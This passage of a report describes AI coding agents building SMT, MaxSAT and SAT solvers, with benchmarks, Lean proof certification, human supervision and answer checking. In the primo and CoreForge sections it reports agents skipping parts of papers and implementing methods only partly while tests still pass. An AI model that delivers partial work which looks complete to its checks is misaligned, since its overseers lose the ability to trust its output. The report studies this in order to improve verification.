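On the SMT-LIB benchmarks for equality with uninterpreted functions, LLM2SMT solved 7,468 formulas with a limit of 180 seconds each, compared with 7,494 for cvc5 and 7,500 for z3. Without preprocessing it solved 7,355, so the diamond technique and the other simplifications together added 113. When the researchers switched off theory propagation, a standard technique that the agent had implemented, the total rose slightly, from 7,468 to 7,478.

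The small gap to z3 makes LLM2SMT look stronger than it is, because most of these benchmarks are easy for mature solvers. Dutertre reported more than a decade ago that Yices 2.2 solved every formula then in the collection within 20 minutes each. The solvers differ more in speed. z3 finished within one second of the fastest solver on 7,491 formulas, compared with 6,486 for LLM2SMT. Much of LLM2SMT's strength also comes from CaDiCaL, which was written by human experts and does all the Boolean search.

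### Proofs for UNSAT answers

Agreement with z3 on thousands of formulas is good evidence that a solver is sound, but it does not prove that any particular UNSAT answer is correct. Janota and Olšák therefore asked the agent to make the solver produce a proof of each UNSAT answer in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Adding these proofs was the hardest part of the project, and verified compilers require the same kind of work on a larger scale.

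Lean certified 285 of 4,169 attempts, or about 7%. In 2,244 cases, grind, a Lean tool for automatic proofs, failed. Another 1,314 attempts ran out of time, and the other 326 hit other resource limits. The blog post reports 3,969 attempts, but the categories in the paper add up to 4,169. The experiment revealed no wrong answers. A failed attempt leaves the user without a certificate, but it does not mean the UNSAT answer is false.

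At first, the solver put each problem and its proof into a single theorem. Some problems had thousands of assumptions, and Lean had trouble even reading them. In the revised design, each theory lemma became a separate small theorem, which grind proved. A second tool, bv_decide, then combined these theorems by Boolean reasoning. The proof was therefore split between theory and Boolean reasoning in the same way as the solver's work.

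The agent had trouble with this division and kept using grind on goals that also required reasoning about "or". The researchers could not explain to it that grind should receive only easy steps. The problem was severe for the diamonds, because the equalities added in preprocessing need both kinds of reasoning. Each branch implies x1 = x2 by equality reasoning, and since one of the branches must hold, x1 = x2 follows by Boolean reasoning.

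After explanations had failed to help the agent, the researchers eventually wrote a correct Lean proof for diamonds themselves. The paper prints a version of such a proof, in which four small theorems cover the four routes through two diamonds, a fifth links the resulting equalities, and bv_decide completes the proof. With this example, the agent could build the pattern into the solver's proof output. The team wrote no solver code by hand, but it had to write this proof.

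Janota and Olšák concluded that complete proof output appeared to be beyond the model. Newer agents have since done much better in a related project. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) reports that agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, extended z3 to produce a certificate with each UNSAT answer, wrote checkers for these certificates, and proved the checkers correct. All 3,726 queries in the main test passed.

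Better models are probably only part of the explanation. In Philipp's format, each logical step names the earlier steps it depends on, and each equality comes with an explicit derivation, so the checker does not have to search for the argument. LLM2SMT left much of that search to Lean, which its authors admit was not the best tool for it. Philipp's perfect score also covers only a limited kind of query, taken from the project's own checkers and example programs. The format was designed to fit those queries, and a person reviewed the specifications. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the failure in March as a lasting limit of coding agents.

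### How primo was built

The second solver, primo, handles a different theory, linear real arithmetic, in which statements compare sums such as 2x + 3y with constants. Its theory solver uses a variant of the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear inequalities. It gives each sum a name, such as s for x + y, and keeps a current value for every variable. When a value violates a bound, the solver adjusts other variables to repair it. If x is at least 4, y is at least 3 and s is at most 6, no adjustment can satisfy all three bounds, so the theory solver returns them as a conflict.

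Janota and Jakubův used Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's Codex with several GPT-5 models. In about a month, the agents produced 35,000 lines of code, 14,000 lines of tests and roughly a thousand commits, or saved sets of changes. A rule forbade the agents to read other SMT solvers' source code, but they could look at those solvers' running times and statistics. Two plagiarism detectors found only some boilerplate in common with four existing solvers. This result does not rule out that the models learned from that code in training.

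The work followed a loop:

1. Literature. The agent searches for relevant papers and studies them, along with any that the researchers supply.
2. Choice of target. A person helps decide which technique or bottleneck to tackle next.
3. Implementation. The agent writes the code.
4. Testing. The agent fuzzes the solver and shrinks the inputs that fail.
5. Measurement. The agent profiles the program to see where the time goes and runs benchmarks to assess progress.
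6. Record. The agent documents the work in plain English, and the next round starts from these notes.

The second step, choosing the next target, depended most on people. Janota and Jakubův write that it often takes intuition, and they found it best to let the agent finish a well-defined task and then ask for human input.

People also had to check whether the agent had used the literature properly. Janota and Jakubův report that it readily skipped parts of papers, both those it had found itself and those they had supplied, or followed them carelessly. Supplying a paper does not ensure that the code follows it, a concern that also applies to CoreForge, a MaxSAT solver built from research papers. The agent also usually began with a naive implementation, and making it efficient took considerable supervision.

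The agent also made useful proposals of its own. The paper lists several techniques that it proposed and implemented "in collaboration with the authors", among them:

- Shared variables. The bounds x + y ≤ 6 and x + y ≤ 7 refer to the same sum, so one extra variable can serve both.
- Small numbers. Profiling showed that the library for exact arithmetic allocated memory even for small numbers. A wrapper now stores these directly.
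- Guesses that fit the current values. When the SAT engine has to guess whether x < 5 holds, it chooses the answer that agrees with the current value of x, so the theory solver has nothing to repair.
- Elimination of one-sided variables. If y occurs only in statements such as x + 5 < y and x + 10 < y, a large enough y satisfies them all. The solver can remove these statements and choose y at the end.

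Some of these techniques had already been published. For instance, the researchers learned only afterwards that an earlier paper had described the treatment of small numbers. The phrase "in collaboration" also makes it hard to tell how much of each idea came from the agent. But the agent clearly did more than write code for strategies that people had chosen.

Testing still needed human attention. Random fuzzing missed some bugs, either because it was not thorough enough or because it started from unsuitable examples. The team added hand-written fuzzers for particular kinds of formula and found more bugs. Some of the trouble came from functions with true/false arguments, which had also caused false UNSAT answers in LLM2SMT. Newer models had not eliminated this problem, and the agent's usual tests had not covered it well enough. Janota and Jakubův describe no proof output for primo, so confidence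 in its UNSAT answers depends on such tests and on comparison with other solvers.

### Tuning, and the comparison with opensmt

primo has about 90 options, many of which switch individual techniques on or off. To find a good combination, the researchers used an automatic search program, which an agent had also written. The program changes one setting at a time, keeps changes that make the solver faster and occasionally makes random changes to escape from a dead end. The agent selected 11 settings for the search by analysing primo's source code, a job that normally requires someone who knows the solver well.

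The best configuration differed from the default in only two settings. It switched on guesses that fit the current values and the elimination of one-sided variables, both of which the agent had helped to propose.

The researchers compared primo with opensmt and yices, the two best solvers for this theory at SMT-COMP 2026, the annual SMT competition. They ran the solvers on all 1,753 SMT-LIB formulas for the theory with a time limit of 30 seconds, then on the 519 competition formulas with the competition's limit of 1,200 seconds.

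| Solver | Solved in 30 s (of 1,753) | Satisfiable (of 946) | Unsatisfiable (of 683) | Solved in 1,200 s (of 519) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| primo, tuned | 1,599 | 890 | 614 | 504 |
| opensmt, default | 1,578 | 853 | 637 | 502 |
| yices, default | 1,563 | 889 | 580 | 495 |
| primo, default | 1,536 | 857 | 585 | 499 |

The remaining 124 formulas in the 30-second test have no recorded status. The tuned primo solved the most formulas at both limits, but opensmt still solved 23 more of the unsatisfiable ones. Together, the two solvers solved 1,639 formulas within 30 seconds. Opensmt added 40 formulas to primo's total, 28 of them unsatisfiable.

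With a time limit of 1,200 seconds, primo's lead over opensmt shrank to two formulas. Its PAR-2 score was 13% better, a difference of 6,931 seconds. The paper adds up the times instead of averaging them, so each unsolved formula adds 2,400 seconds to a solver's score, and opensmt's two extra failures account for 4,800 seconds of the difference.

Without tuning, primo solved 42 fewer formulas than opensmt at the short time limit and three fewer at the long one. The tuned version solved 77 formulas that the default had missed, 62 of them from a single family of program-analysis problems, and missed 14 that the default had solved. The state-of-the-art result therefore depended on a tuning search that the researchers applied to primo but not to its rivals.

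Mature solvers can also gain from tuning, so a tuned opensmt might well regain first place. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, had agents adjust the options of cvc5. On 354 linear real arithmetic problems from 2026 that the agents had not trained on, the number solved within 24 seconds rose from 303 to 324. This is a gain of about 7%, compared with 4% from tuning primo in the 30-second test. The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues counted only satisfiable answers and took the figure for the official cvc5 from competition runs on other machines. Tuning does not always help, and the same campaign made cvc5 worse on nonlinear real arithmetic.

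Janota and Jakubův guarded against overfitting, in which a solver does well only on the formulas used to tune it. The search program used 473 formulas, which did not include 325 of the competition's 519. On these 325, the tuned primo solved 312, opensmt 310 and the default primo 308. However, most of the 325 probably still influenced the tuning, because they chose the final configuration by running the best candidates on the whole SMT-LIB collection, which probably contains most of them. Any bias from this choice is likely to be small because only two settings changed, but it could still account for the tuned primo's two-formula lead over opensmt.

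primo is therefore a strong solver for one theory, and it came close to the competition winner even before tuning. Its extension to formulas that combine arithmetic with uninterpreted functions is less mature. There it roughly matched cvc5 but was much slower than yices.

### What changed between March and September

Some kinds of human help seem to have become unnecessary in the six months between the two papers. In March, people had to point out to the LLM2SMT agent that a logic solver must handle "and" and "or". The primo paper describes no comparable help, and its agent routinely used fuzzing, delta-debugging and profiling. The agent also searched the literature, proposed techniques and designed the tuning experiment, whereas the LLM2SMT researchers had supplied the central paper and identified the diamond problem themselves.

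The researchers gave other help earlier, during setup. The agent did not write its own SAT engine for primo, but the researchers had specified CaDiCaL and the other main libraries from the beginning, perhaps because of what they had learned from LLM2SMT.

People still chose many of the targets, noticed when the agent had departed from a paper, pushed it beyond its first, naive implementations and found gaps in the tests. These tasks call for more judgement than most of the early corrections to LLM2SMT, and all require someone who knows what a good solver should look like. The hand-written example proof cannot be compared with anything in primo, which was not required to produce proofs.

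The comparison is only suggestive, because the theory changed along with the models. Linear arithmetic needs a different algorithm and has its own literature, so some parts may have been easier for the agent and others harder. Janota also had more experience of supervising agents by then, and primo's treatment of equality drew heavily on LLM2SMT. The first paper focuses on the agent's mistakes and the second on the solver's techniques, so some corrections to primo may have gone unreported. A better test would be to give a newer model the original LLM2SMT prompt and count how often a person had to step in.

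## CoreForge: a MaxSAT solver built from research papers

In 2026, Ruben Martins of Carnegie Mellon University had language models build CoreForge, a MaxSAT solver, from about 30 research papers instead of an existing solver's code. Martins directed the work throughout but left the programming to the models. CoreForge gave no wrong answers in its tests, but it solved fewer formulas than the best hand-written solvers. Some of its methods also departed from the papers, as had happened with primo.

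### MaxSAT and core-guided search

MaxSAT asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. For example:

(x), (not x), (y)

No assignment satisfies all three clauses, because x cannot be both true and false. Setting x and y to true satisfies two of them, which is the maximum. Solvers usually count the clauses that fail, so the optimal value here is one.

Most applications also have hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, which a solution may violate for a penalty. The MaxSAT Evaluation (2021), the annual contest for these solvers, added university course timetabling to its benchmarks. In timetabling, a hard clause could prevent two classes from using the same room at once, and a soft clause could represent a lecturer's wish for free Fridays. CoreForge handles unweighted MaxSAT, in which all soft clauses count equally.

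Many MaxSAT solvers, including CoreForge, use a core-guided method. An unsatisfiable core is a set of clauses that cannot all hold together. The method finds a core, allows one of its clauses to fail and tries again:

1. Test. A SAT solver checks whether all three clauses can hold. It answers UNSAT and returns the core (x), (not x).
2. Raise the bound. At least one clause in the core has to fail, so the cost is at least one.
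3. Relax. The MaxSAT solver replaces the two clauses with (x or r) and (not x or s), and adds the condition that r and s cannot both be true. Making r or s true lets one of the original clauses fail.
4. Repeat. The SAT solver now finds a solution in which x, y and s are true and r is false. Its cost is one, which equals the lower bound, so no better solution exists.

If the formula also contained (not y), the second test would fail too, with (y) and (not y) as the core. The bound would rise to two, and the third test would succeed.

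Variants of the method differ in how they collect and relax cores. *A Comparative Analysis of UNSAT Core Extraction Methodologies for Unweighted MaxSAT*, a student report that Martins supervised, describes an algorithm called MSU3, which starts by collecting cores that have no soft clauses in common. Any solution must leave at least one soft clause in each core unsatisfied, so ten such cores prove that it must leave at least ten unsatisfied.

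A formula can have many cores, and the order in which a solver finds them determines which SAT problems it has to solve next. *Revisiting SAT-Based Solvers* (Alòs, Ansótegui and Torres, 2026) discusses sequences that are exponentially harder than others and ways to avoid them. One version of CoreForge includes a new technique, core-sequence lookahead, which does extra work to choose a better sequence.

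### Four weeks of papers, prompts and audits

Martins chose the papers and set the goals, then discussed the papers and possible plans with ChatGPT. Codex then wrote the code from a prompt. Language models audited the result, and further prompts followed for revisions. Martins ran the tests and decided what to keep. After about four weeks, over 70 large prompts and about 120 commits, CoreForge had more than 25,000 lines of C++.

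People contributed more of the strategy for CoreForge than they did in the later cycles of the work on ABC. Martins, who led the project, was also an expert who had organised the 2023 MaxSAT Evaluation with Berg, Järvisalo and colleagues (2023). The project therefore provides little evidence of what someone without this background could have achieved with the same models and papers.

Many components took several rounds of prompts and corrections. The agent implemented some methods only partly, or differently from the papers. As the program grew, Martins had to spend more effort making its parts work together.

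Integration is hard in a solver like this because its parts have to agree about the formula and its cost. If preprocessing finds two soft clauses that must fail and removes them, every later component has to add two to the costs it calculates. A core minimiser, which removes unnecessary clauses from a core, has to work on the reduced formula, but the final assignment has to fit the original. Each component can follow its paper correctly and the solver can still give a wrong result. A paper on one technique is unlikely to specify how that technique should interact with all the others in a particular program.

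### Correct answers from the wrong algorithm

Partial implementations are hard to notice because the optimal cost of a formula doesn't depend on the method used to find it. A program could ignore cores and check whether all soft clauses can be satisfied, then all but one, then all but two, until it succeeds. For the three-clause example, it would report a cost of one, just like a core-guided solver. Both methods are correct, so checking only their answers can't distinguish them, however many formulas are tested.

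A simpler MaxSAT solver and a core-guided one can differ greatly in speed. For a formula with 100,000 soft clauses, the simpler solver has to handle a condition such as "at most one of these 100,000 clauses fails". A core-guided solver that has found a core of five clauses needs to relax only those five.

The same tests can also miss smaller omissions. The answers would still be correct if a core minimiser returned every core unchanged, or if a lookahead procedure compared several sequences but always chose the first. The AutoSAT listing contains a real example of this problem in a SAT solver, where the conflict analysis learned nothing from its conflicts.

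Slow runs may be a sign that something is missing, but they can have other causes. The running time of OLL, a leading core-guided algorithm, varies considerably with design choices such as how it reformulates the problem after each core. A slow program may therefore follow the paper but make a poor design choice where the paper doesn't specify one. Fast runs can also be misleading if another component solves the formula before the core-guided part has done much.

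Tests of a solver's internal steps would be more informative. On the three-clause example, a core-guided solver should call the SAT solver twice and relax two clauses, not three. Developers can also switch off core minimisation and see whether the cores become larger. But someone has to know what to expect and think to check it. Audits by language models can help, but a model that misunderstood a paper when writing the code may misunderstand it again during review.

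The difference may not matter to a user who needs only the optimal cost, if the program is fast enough. It matters more for research, because a benchmark measures the code as written. If a lookahead procedure differs from the method in a paper, a poor result is not good evidence against that method.

### Results on 417 benchmark formulas

Martins tested three versions of CoreForge on 417 selected formulas from the 2024 MaxSAT Evaluation. The baseline uses core-guided search. The second version adds SCIP and CP-SAT, two existing optimisation programs that can solve integer linear programs, in which whole-number variables must satisfy linear inequalities. For example, the clause (x or y) becomes x + y ≥ 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The third version adds lookahead.

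| Solver | Formulas solved | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| maxcdcl-openwbo300 | 354 | Martins's machines, 900-second limit |
| UWrMaxSat-SCIP-MaxPre | 348 | Martins's machines, 900-second limit |
| At least one CoreForge version | 332 | Martins's machines, 900-second limit |
| CoreForge, baseline | 308 | Martins's machines, 900-second limit |
| CoreForge with lookahead | 306 | Martins's machines, 900-second limit |
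| CoreForge with integer programming | 302 | Martins's machines, 900-second limit |
| Pacose | 292 | 2024 evaluation, 1,200-second limit |
| Exact | 274 | 2024 evaluation, 1,200-second limit |

The best single version solved 46 fewer formulas than the strongest rival. Together, the three versions solved 19 formulas that this rival missed, and missed 41 that it solved. A second strong rival solved 348 formulas. The three versions solved 9 that it missed, and missed 25 that it solved. These combined results are generous to CoreForge, because they count a formula as solved if any of the three versions solved it. To match them, a user would have to run all three or know in advance which one to choose for each formula.

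The additions to the baseline helped on some formulas and hurt on others. Integer programming solved 14 formulas that the baseline had missed but failed on 20 that the baseline had solved, mostly because SCIP or CP-SAT took too long on large formulas. Lookahead solved 10 formulas that neither of the other versions could, but its total was two below the baseline's. Lookahead's limits are set as a number of conflicts in the SAT solver, and the same number of conflicts can take much longer on some formulas than on others.

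Martins attributes these losses to missing safeguards rather than basic weaknesses of the techniques, and proposes a direct time limit for lookahead and a smaller budget for integer programming on large formulas. This is plausible, since the three versions clearly complement one another. However, *Integer Linear Programming Preprocessing for Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) warns that dividing the work well between solvers takes a lot of tuning, and the result may suit only the benchmarks used for tuning. Even choosing the best current version for each formula would solve only 332 formulas, 16 fewer than UWrMaxSat-SCIP-MaxPre.

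The differences in machines and time limits in the table probably matter less than might be expected. maxcdcl-openwbo300 solved 354 formulas both on Martins's machines and in the official evaluation, and UWrMaxSat-SCIP-MaxPre solved 348 and 341 respectively. The choice of formulas or the length of the time limit may matter more. According to the same 2025 paper, wmaxcdcl-openwbo1200 won the unweighted track in 2024, but it solved only 316 of the 417 formulas, eight more than CoreForge's baseline. Several other solvers did much better than the official winner on this subset, so the baseline's close result does not mean that CoreForge almost matched the year's best solver.

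An official evaluation against current rivals would rank CoreForge more clearly. *The MaxSAT Evaluation 2026* (Berg, 2026) set a final solver deadline of 17 May and announced that the results would appear at the SAT 2026 conference. It is unclear whether CoreForge entered, so it has no confirmed placing. The rules also ask authors to explain, as far as is practical, where their solver comes from, which would be especially useful for a program that a model wrote from other people's papers.

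### How much "no wrong answers" shows

Neither the benchmark formulas nor fuzzing revealed a wrong answer in the versions that Martins tested. This is good evidence against common errors but weaker evidence against rare ones. The baseline solved 308 formulas. If these were independent, random samples from a solver's normal work, a solver that gave one wrong answer in a thousand would still get all 308 right about 73% of the time. But benchmark formulas are not random samples, and formulas from one application may all miss the same bug. Fuzzing adds many more cases but can also miss bugs, as it did with primo.

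Substituting the reported assignment into the formula checks its cost but does not detect a false core. Suppose a solver wrongly concludes that (x) and (y) cannot both hold. It raises the lower bound by one and may then accept as optimal an assignment that fails one of them. The assignment has the reported cost, so it passes the substitution test. Detecting the error requires either a better assignment from another solver or a check of the proof that no better one exists.

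Several solvers can also return the same wrong answer. Paxian and Biere found a formula with nine clauses and six variables on which five solvers, including the top four from the main weighted track in 2022, reported an optimal cost of two. A sixth solver found an assignment with a cost of one. Three of the five used SCIP for preprocessing and gave the correct answer when the researchers switched it off. CoreForge can also call SCIP, so an error in its answers would not necessarily come from the code the agent wrote.

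SCIP can also hide errors in the rest of a solver. Paxian and Biere point out that some solvers run SCIP for a fixed period before using their own methods. If a fuzzer stops each run before this period ends, it tests only SCIP. Fuzzing the baseline separately avoids this problem for CoreForge.

CoreForge may have fewer opportunities for error than the solvers in that study, most of which competed in weighted tracks. Some of their failures appeared only with very large weights, which CoreForge, as an unweighted solver, does not have to handle. A clean result is also achievable with enough testing. Pacose's developers used Paxian and Biere's fuzzer throughout their work, and the solver's certificate-producing version showed no failures when weights stayed below its limit of 2^62.

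Certificates would provide stronger evidence about individual answers, because they can prove that no lower cost is possible, while an assignment proves only that a certain cost is achievable. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving*, Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2026) added such proofs to MaxCDCL, a leading solver that uses a different search method. Recording the proofs slowed the solver only a little, but checking them remained difficult.

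No person read CoreForge's code. This makes hidden errors more likely, though perhaps not by much, given how many expert-written solvers failed when Paxian and Biere fuzzed them. For finding wrong answers, longer fuzzing and certificates may be a better use of time than reading 25,000 lines. A reader who knows the algorithms would help most by checking whether the code follows the papers, which neither fuzzing nor certificates can establish.

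## Specialised SAT solvers written without human steering

People directed the work on LLM2SMT, primo and CoreForge throughout. In September 2026, Green and colleagues reported an experiment in which agents received no human help once a run had started. The agents wrote a separate SAT solver for each of 189 kinds of formula, and for most kinds the new solver beat the best of four recent competition winners. This is strong evidence that agents can write good solvers without steering when the task suits them.

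The researchers call their approach automated hyperspecialisation. Unlike a general solver such as Kissat, which has to accept any formula, a specialised solver needs to handle only formulas from one source, such as a compiler that assigns variables to processor registers. It can therefore use shortcuts that would fail on other formulas. Writing a whole solver for one kind of formula was rarely worth an expert's time, but an agent did it for $37 on average.

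### One run, step by step

The formulas came from the Global Benchmark Database, which collects formulas from more than twenty years of SAT competitions. It contains 31,809 formulas in 189 families. The formulas in a family have a common origin, and family sizes range from 2 formulas to 9,842. A run went as follows:

1. Split. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of a family's formulas to a training set for the agent and kept the other 20% hidden for validation.
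2. Start. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, received a prompt, the documentation for one proof format and the skeleton of a C++ program. It was not allowed to use the internet, because the database is public and the agent might have found the hidden formulas there.
3. Analysis. The agent examined the training formulas to work out what problem they encoded.
4. Coding. It wrote a solver from scratch and tested it locally. It could run Kissat and CaDiCaL for comparison, but its own solver could not call them.
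5. Evaluation. The agent submitted the solver to an external server, which ran it on both sets of formulas with a limit of 600 seconds each and checked every answer independently. The agent saw only the training results.
6. Revision. The agent could submit up to ten versions within two hours of active time. The clock stopped while it waited for the server. If the agent finished early, a supervising program told it to continue.
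7. Selection. The system kept the version with the best training score.

Three agents worked separately on each family, each using a different proof format, for a total of 567 runs. The formats were DPR, GRAT and VeriPB, the three that the SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists for the main track. For each family, the researchers picked the solver with the best training score and tested it on the hidden formulas.

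### Recovering the problem behind the clauses

One family encodes a puzzle about placing rooks on a chessboard so that no two share a row. Nine rooks cannot fit on a board with eight rows, because each row holds at most one. A SAT formula has no direct way to count, so a common encoding of "at most one rook in this row" uses a clause for each pair of squares, requiring at least one of the two to be empty. A row of eight squares needs 28 such clauses, and the whole board needs 224. A general solver works through these clauses without representing rooks or rows. The specialised solver detects the pattern, reconstructs the board and answers UNSAT because there are more rooks than rows.

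A solver still has to prove such an answer. VeriPB allows arithmetic on inequalities, so a VeriPB proof can add the limits for the eight rows to show that the board holds at most eight rooks.

Parity constraints offer a similar shortcut. Suppose exactly one of x and y is true, exactly one of y and z, and exactly one of x and z. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, each pair sums to 1, so the three pairs total 3. But each variable appears in two pairs, so the total must be even, which is a contradiction. On large systems of parity constraints, conflict-driven clause learning can need exponentially long proofs, whereas Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, takes polynomial time.

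In another family, the agents found systems of equations whose variables could only be 0 or 1. One specialist solved some of them by a method called meet-in-the-middle. Forty such variables have about a trillion combinations, but the method splits them into two groups of twenty, lists about a million partial sums for each group and looks for two that add up to the required total. This solver was 137 times faster than the best competition winner. A second agent's solver was 106 times faster. The third agent also recovered the equations, but its solver was slower than the winner. The family has only two validation formulas, so these figures are rough, but they still illustrate how much unsteered runs could differ and why it helped to run three.

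None of these methods is new. Green and colleagues used language models to classify the nearly 500,000 lines of code in the 567 selected solvers and found at least forty strategies. About 61% of the solvers built a solution or a proof directly from the structure of the problem. About 58% used conflict-driven clause learning, but only 16% relied on it alone. The researchers conclude that the specialised solvers did well by combining methods from the existing literature with careful low-level programming, rather than by using newly invented algorithms. The language models could have missed an original idea, but the conclusion fits the experience with ABC, where agents refined known methods well and often failed at new ones.

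However, choosing a known method is also a strategic decision. The agents had to discover for themselves that a particular file of clauses described rooks or equations, and then pick a method that suited the problem.

A smaller experiment supports the view that the specialists depended on recovering the original problem. The researchers encoded the same pigeonhole problems, which resemble the rook puzzle, in several ways. The simplest encoding was the largest and one of the worst for general solvers, but it led to the fastest specialist. Compact encodings introduce extra variables, which may hide the original problem from an agent.

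### Results against four competition winners

The comparison used the overall winners of the SAT Competition from 2023 to 2026. For each family, the specialist was compared with whichever of the four scored best on the training formulas. This is a harder test than using any single winner for every family, because each of the four was the best choice for only 17% to 32% of the families.

| Measure | Without checking time | With checking time |
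|---|---|---|
| Families on which the specialist was faster | 121 of 189 | 121 of 189 |
| Mean improvement in PAR-2 | 12 times | 5 times |
| Families with an improvement of at least 100 times | 27% | 14% |

The count is 121 in both columns only by coincidence. When the researchers included checking time, the specialised solvers gained the lead on nine families and lost it on nine others.

The means are geometric, as is usual for ratios. If one specialist is 100 times faster than its rival and another is equally fast, the geometric mean is 10. The improvement on a typical family was smaller than the mean suggests, because 32 families improved more than a thousandfold. The mean for the other 157 is less than five. On one family, binary-tree-parity, the ratio was about 323,000. The competition winner's score cannot exceed 1,200 seconds, twice the time limit, so the specialist took at most about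 four milliseconds per formula.

The specialists did about as well on the hidden formulas as on the training formulas. The median ratio between the two scores was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the competition winners, which had no training phase. So there is little sign that the agents tailored their solvers to individual formulas. The model's own training data may have included some of these public benchmark families, but the model still had to write a program that solved the hidden formulas and justified its answers.

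The $37 cost covers one run, which took an hour and a half on average, including the wait for the server. A single run produced a 4.4-fold improvement on average. The 12-fold improvement comes from the best of three runs, which together cost about $110 per family. Even the first version an agent submitted, after 28 minutes and $11, was 1.7 times faster on average than the best winner.

Someone with only a few formulas to solve would still do better to use an existing solver. In simulations that counted the time spent building a specialised solver, building one became the best policy for most formula families once there were more than 2,000 formulas.

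### Where the specialists fell short

The specialists did not beat the best winner on 68 of the families, more than a third. Most came fairly close, and only two scored more than ten times worse.

The worst result was for the coloring-clique family, where the specialist's score was 10,000 times worse. This family contains ten ordinary formulas and one shuffled formula, with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. The random split put the shuffled formula among the hidden ones, so the agent never saw an example of shuffling, and its solver could not handle it. Each unsolved formula adds 1,200 seconds to the total, while the others take a fraction of a second. Without the shuffled formula, the specialist was 14 times faster than the best winner, or twice as fast with checking. Specialists for other families coped well with shuffled formulas, so the problem was an unrepresentative training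 set. A person who supplies examples to an agent can also choose an unrepresentative set.

Failures on larger families are harder to attribute to chance. The family "agile" consists of circuits translated into clauses. The best competition winner solved 499 of its 520 validation formulas, while the three specialists solved 341, 166 and 98. The formulas in this family may have too little in common for a shortcut, in which case a new solver has to compete with decades of work on general search.

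Some solvers wrote proofs quickly that took a long time to check. On the purdom-instances family, the specialist was 917 times faster than the best winner without checking time, but about 3.6 times slower with it. The setup probably contributed to this, because the prompt asked the agents to keep checking time low but their feedback score did not include it. An agent comparing two versions by score therefore had no reason to prefer the one with the shorter proof.

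Green and colleagues also trained specialists on formulas from five real systems and swapped them in for those systems' own solvers, with mixed results. On new circuits from ORFS, a set of tools and designs for chip development, the specialist was 2.8 times faster at checking whether two versions of a circuit were equivalent, or 1.2 times faster with proof checking. On new circuits related to OpenTitan, a hardware security project, it was 3.5 times faster, or 2.2 times with proof checking, but it refused 8 of the 16 cases.

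For program verification, the existing tools remained better. CBMC, which checks C programs, finished all 15 new tasks, while the specialist finished 14, or 13 when its answers were checked. On the 13 tasks that all versions finished, CBMC's usual solver was more than twice as fast as the specialist, even when the specialist ran without answer checking. Programs like CBMC can also keep a solver running and reuse its work on the next, similar formula, which the specialists did not support. For package installation with Conda, the specialist beat one existing solver without answer checking, but another was about 19 times faster than the specialist. That solver works directly on packages and versions, so it doesn't have to recover this structure from clauses.

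### What the prototype won at the 2026 SAT Competition

According to Green and colleagues, a general-purpose solver that combined more than a hundred prototype specialists won "the SAT track" at the 2026 SAT Competition. This is easy to misread as first place in the whole contest. SAtRes lists the overall winners of the regular tracks:

| Track | Winner | Formulas solved | Time limit per formula |
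|---|---|---|---|
| Main (sequential) | satsuma-iter+kissat | 276 | 5,000 s |
| Parallel (32 cores) | mallob-quick | 300 | 1,000 s |
| Cloud (800 cores) | mallob-quick | 301 | 200 s |

The paper names satsuma-iter+kissat as the year's overall winner, so "the SAT track" probably means a separate ranking for satisfiable formulas. The competition had such rankings, since SAtRes also reports first place in the "UNSAT sub-track" of the parallel track.

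The prize was probably also limited to solvers produced with AI, since the SAT Competition ranks these separately. The Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心 reports in *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026) that a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the satisfiable group of the parallel AI track. The specialists most likely won the corresponding prize in the sequential main track.

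Because of this separation, the list of regular winners does not show whether an AI-generated solver did better than satsuma-iter+kissat. 机器之心 adds that an AI-tuned solver had to outperform the best conventional one to receive a prize. If the same condition applied to AI-generated solvers, the combined specialists must have beaten every conventional rival on satisfiable formulas, which would be a much stronger result. The organisers' description of the tracks does not mention this condition.

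The contest was a demanding test of correctness, because wrong answers from a single specialist, out of more than a hundred, could have disqualified the whole entry. Wrong answers are easier to avoid on satisfiable formulas, because a solver can check its assignment by substituting it into the formula before reporting it. The entry was also tested on unfamiliar formulas. According to its *Benchmarks* page, the SAT Competition requires every main-track team to submit 20 formulas that have not appeared in earlier competitions, though these may still belong to old families.

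It is unclear how the specialists were combined into one program. The competition's proceedings, which describe the solvers, had not appeared when Green and colleagues wrote their paper. The later specialists suggest a simple design. About 97% of them test whether a formula has the expected structure, and most stop quickly if it does not. A combined solver could try the specialists on each formula in turn and use a general method if they all reject it. People or agents would still have to choose the order, the time for each attempt and the general method, and it is not known which of them did.

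The entry is also not a direct test of the 567 runs, because the prototypes must have come from an earlier stage of the project. The SAT Competition (2026) set a solver deadline of 26 April, but the researchers compared models for their main experiment in May and switched to GPT-5.6 Sol after its release. The later runs had no human input, but that does not show how much help the prototypes received.

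### Checking answers instead of trusting code

Nobody could have reviewed half a million lines of solver code by hand, and the researchers argue that nobody needs to. In their view, agents can safely write specialists for a task that meets three conditions:

- Varied workloads. The inputs come in different kinds, so a program for one kind can beat a general program.
- A measurable goal. The agent can tell whether one version is better than another, for example from its PAR-2 score.
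- Results that are cheap to check. A separate program can confirm each answer with reasonable effort.

The first two conditions make specialisation worthwhile, and checking makes it safe. If a correct checker examines every answer and passes on only those it can confirm, no bug in the solver can give the user a false answer. The solver's quality then affects only how many answers the user receives and how quickly. The user needs to trust only a small checker, which researchers have formally verified, rather than half a million lines of unread code.

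This also explains why memory faults matter less here than they did for SATLUTION. They do not give the user a false result. If a fault crashes the solver, the formula counts as unsolved. If it corrupts the answer, the checker rejects the answer, as happened to the specialist that lost a minus sign at the edge of its buffer. If it does not affect the answer, the answer is still correct.

Failures also did less harm in the later experiment than in SATLUTION. SATLUTION's versions built on one another, so a fault in a promising version had to be found and repaired before the work could continue. In the later experiment, a crash used up one of an agent's ten submissions, but the system still kept the best correct version. The agents also had AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports where a program uses memory incorrectly, which gave them some of the diagnostic help a person might otherwise have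 provided.

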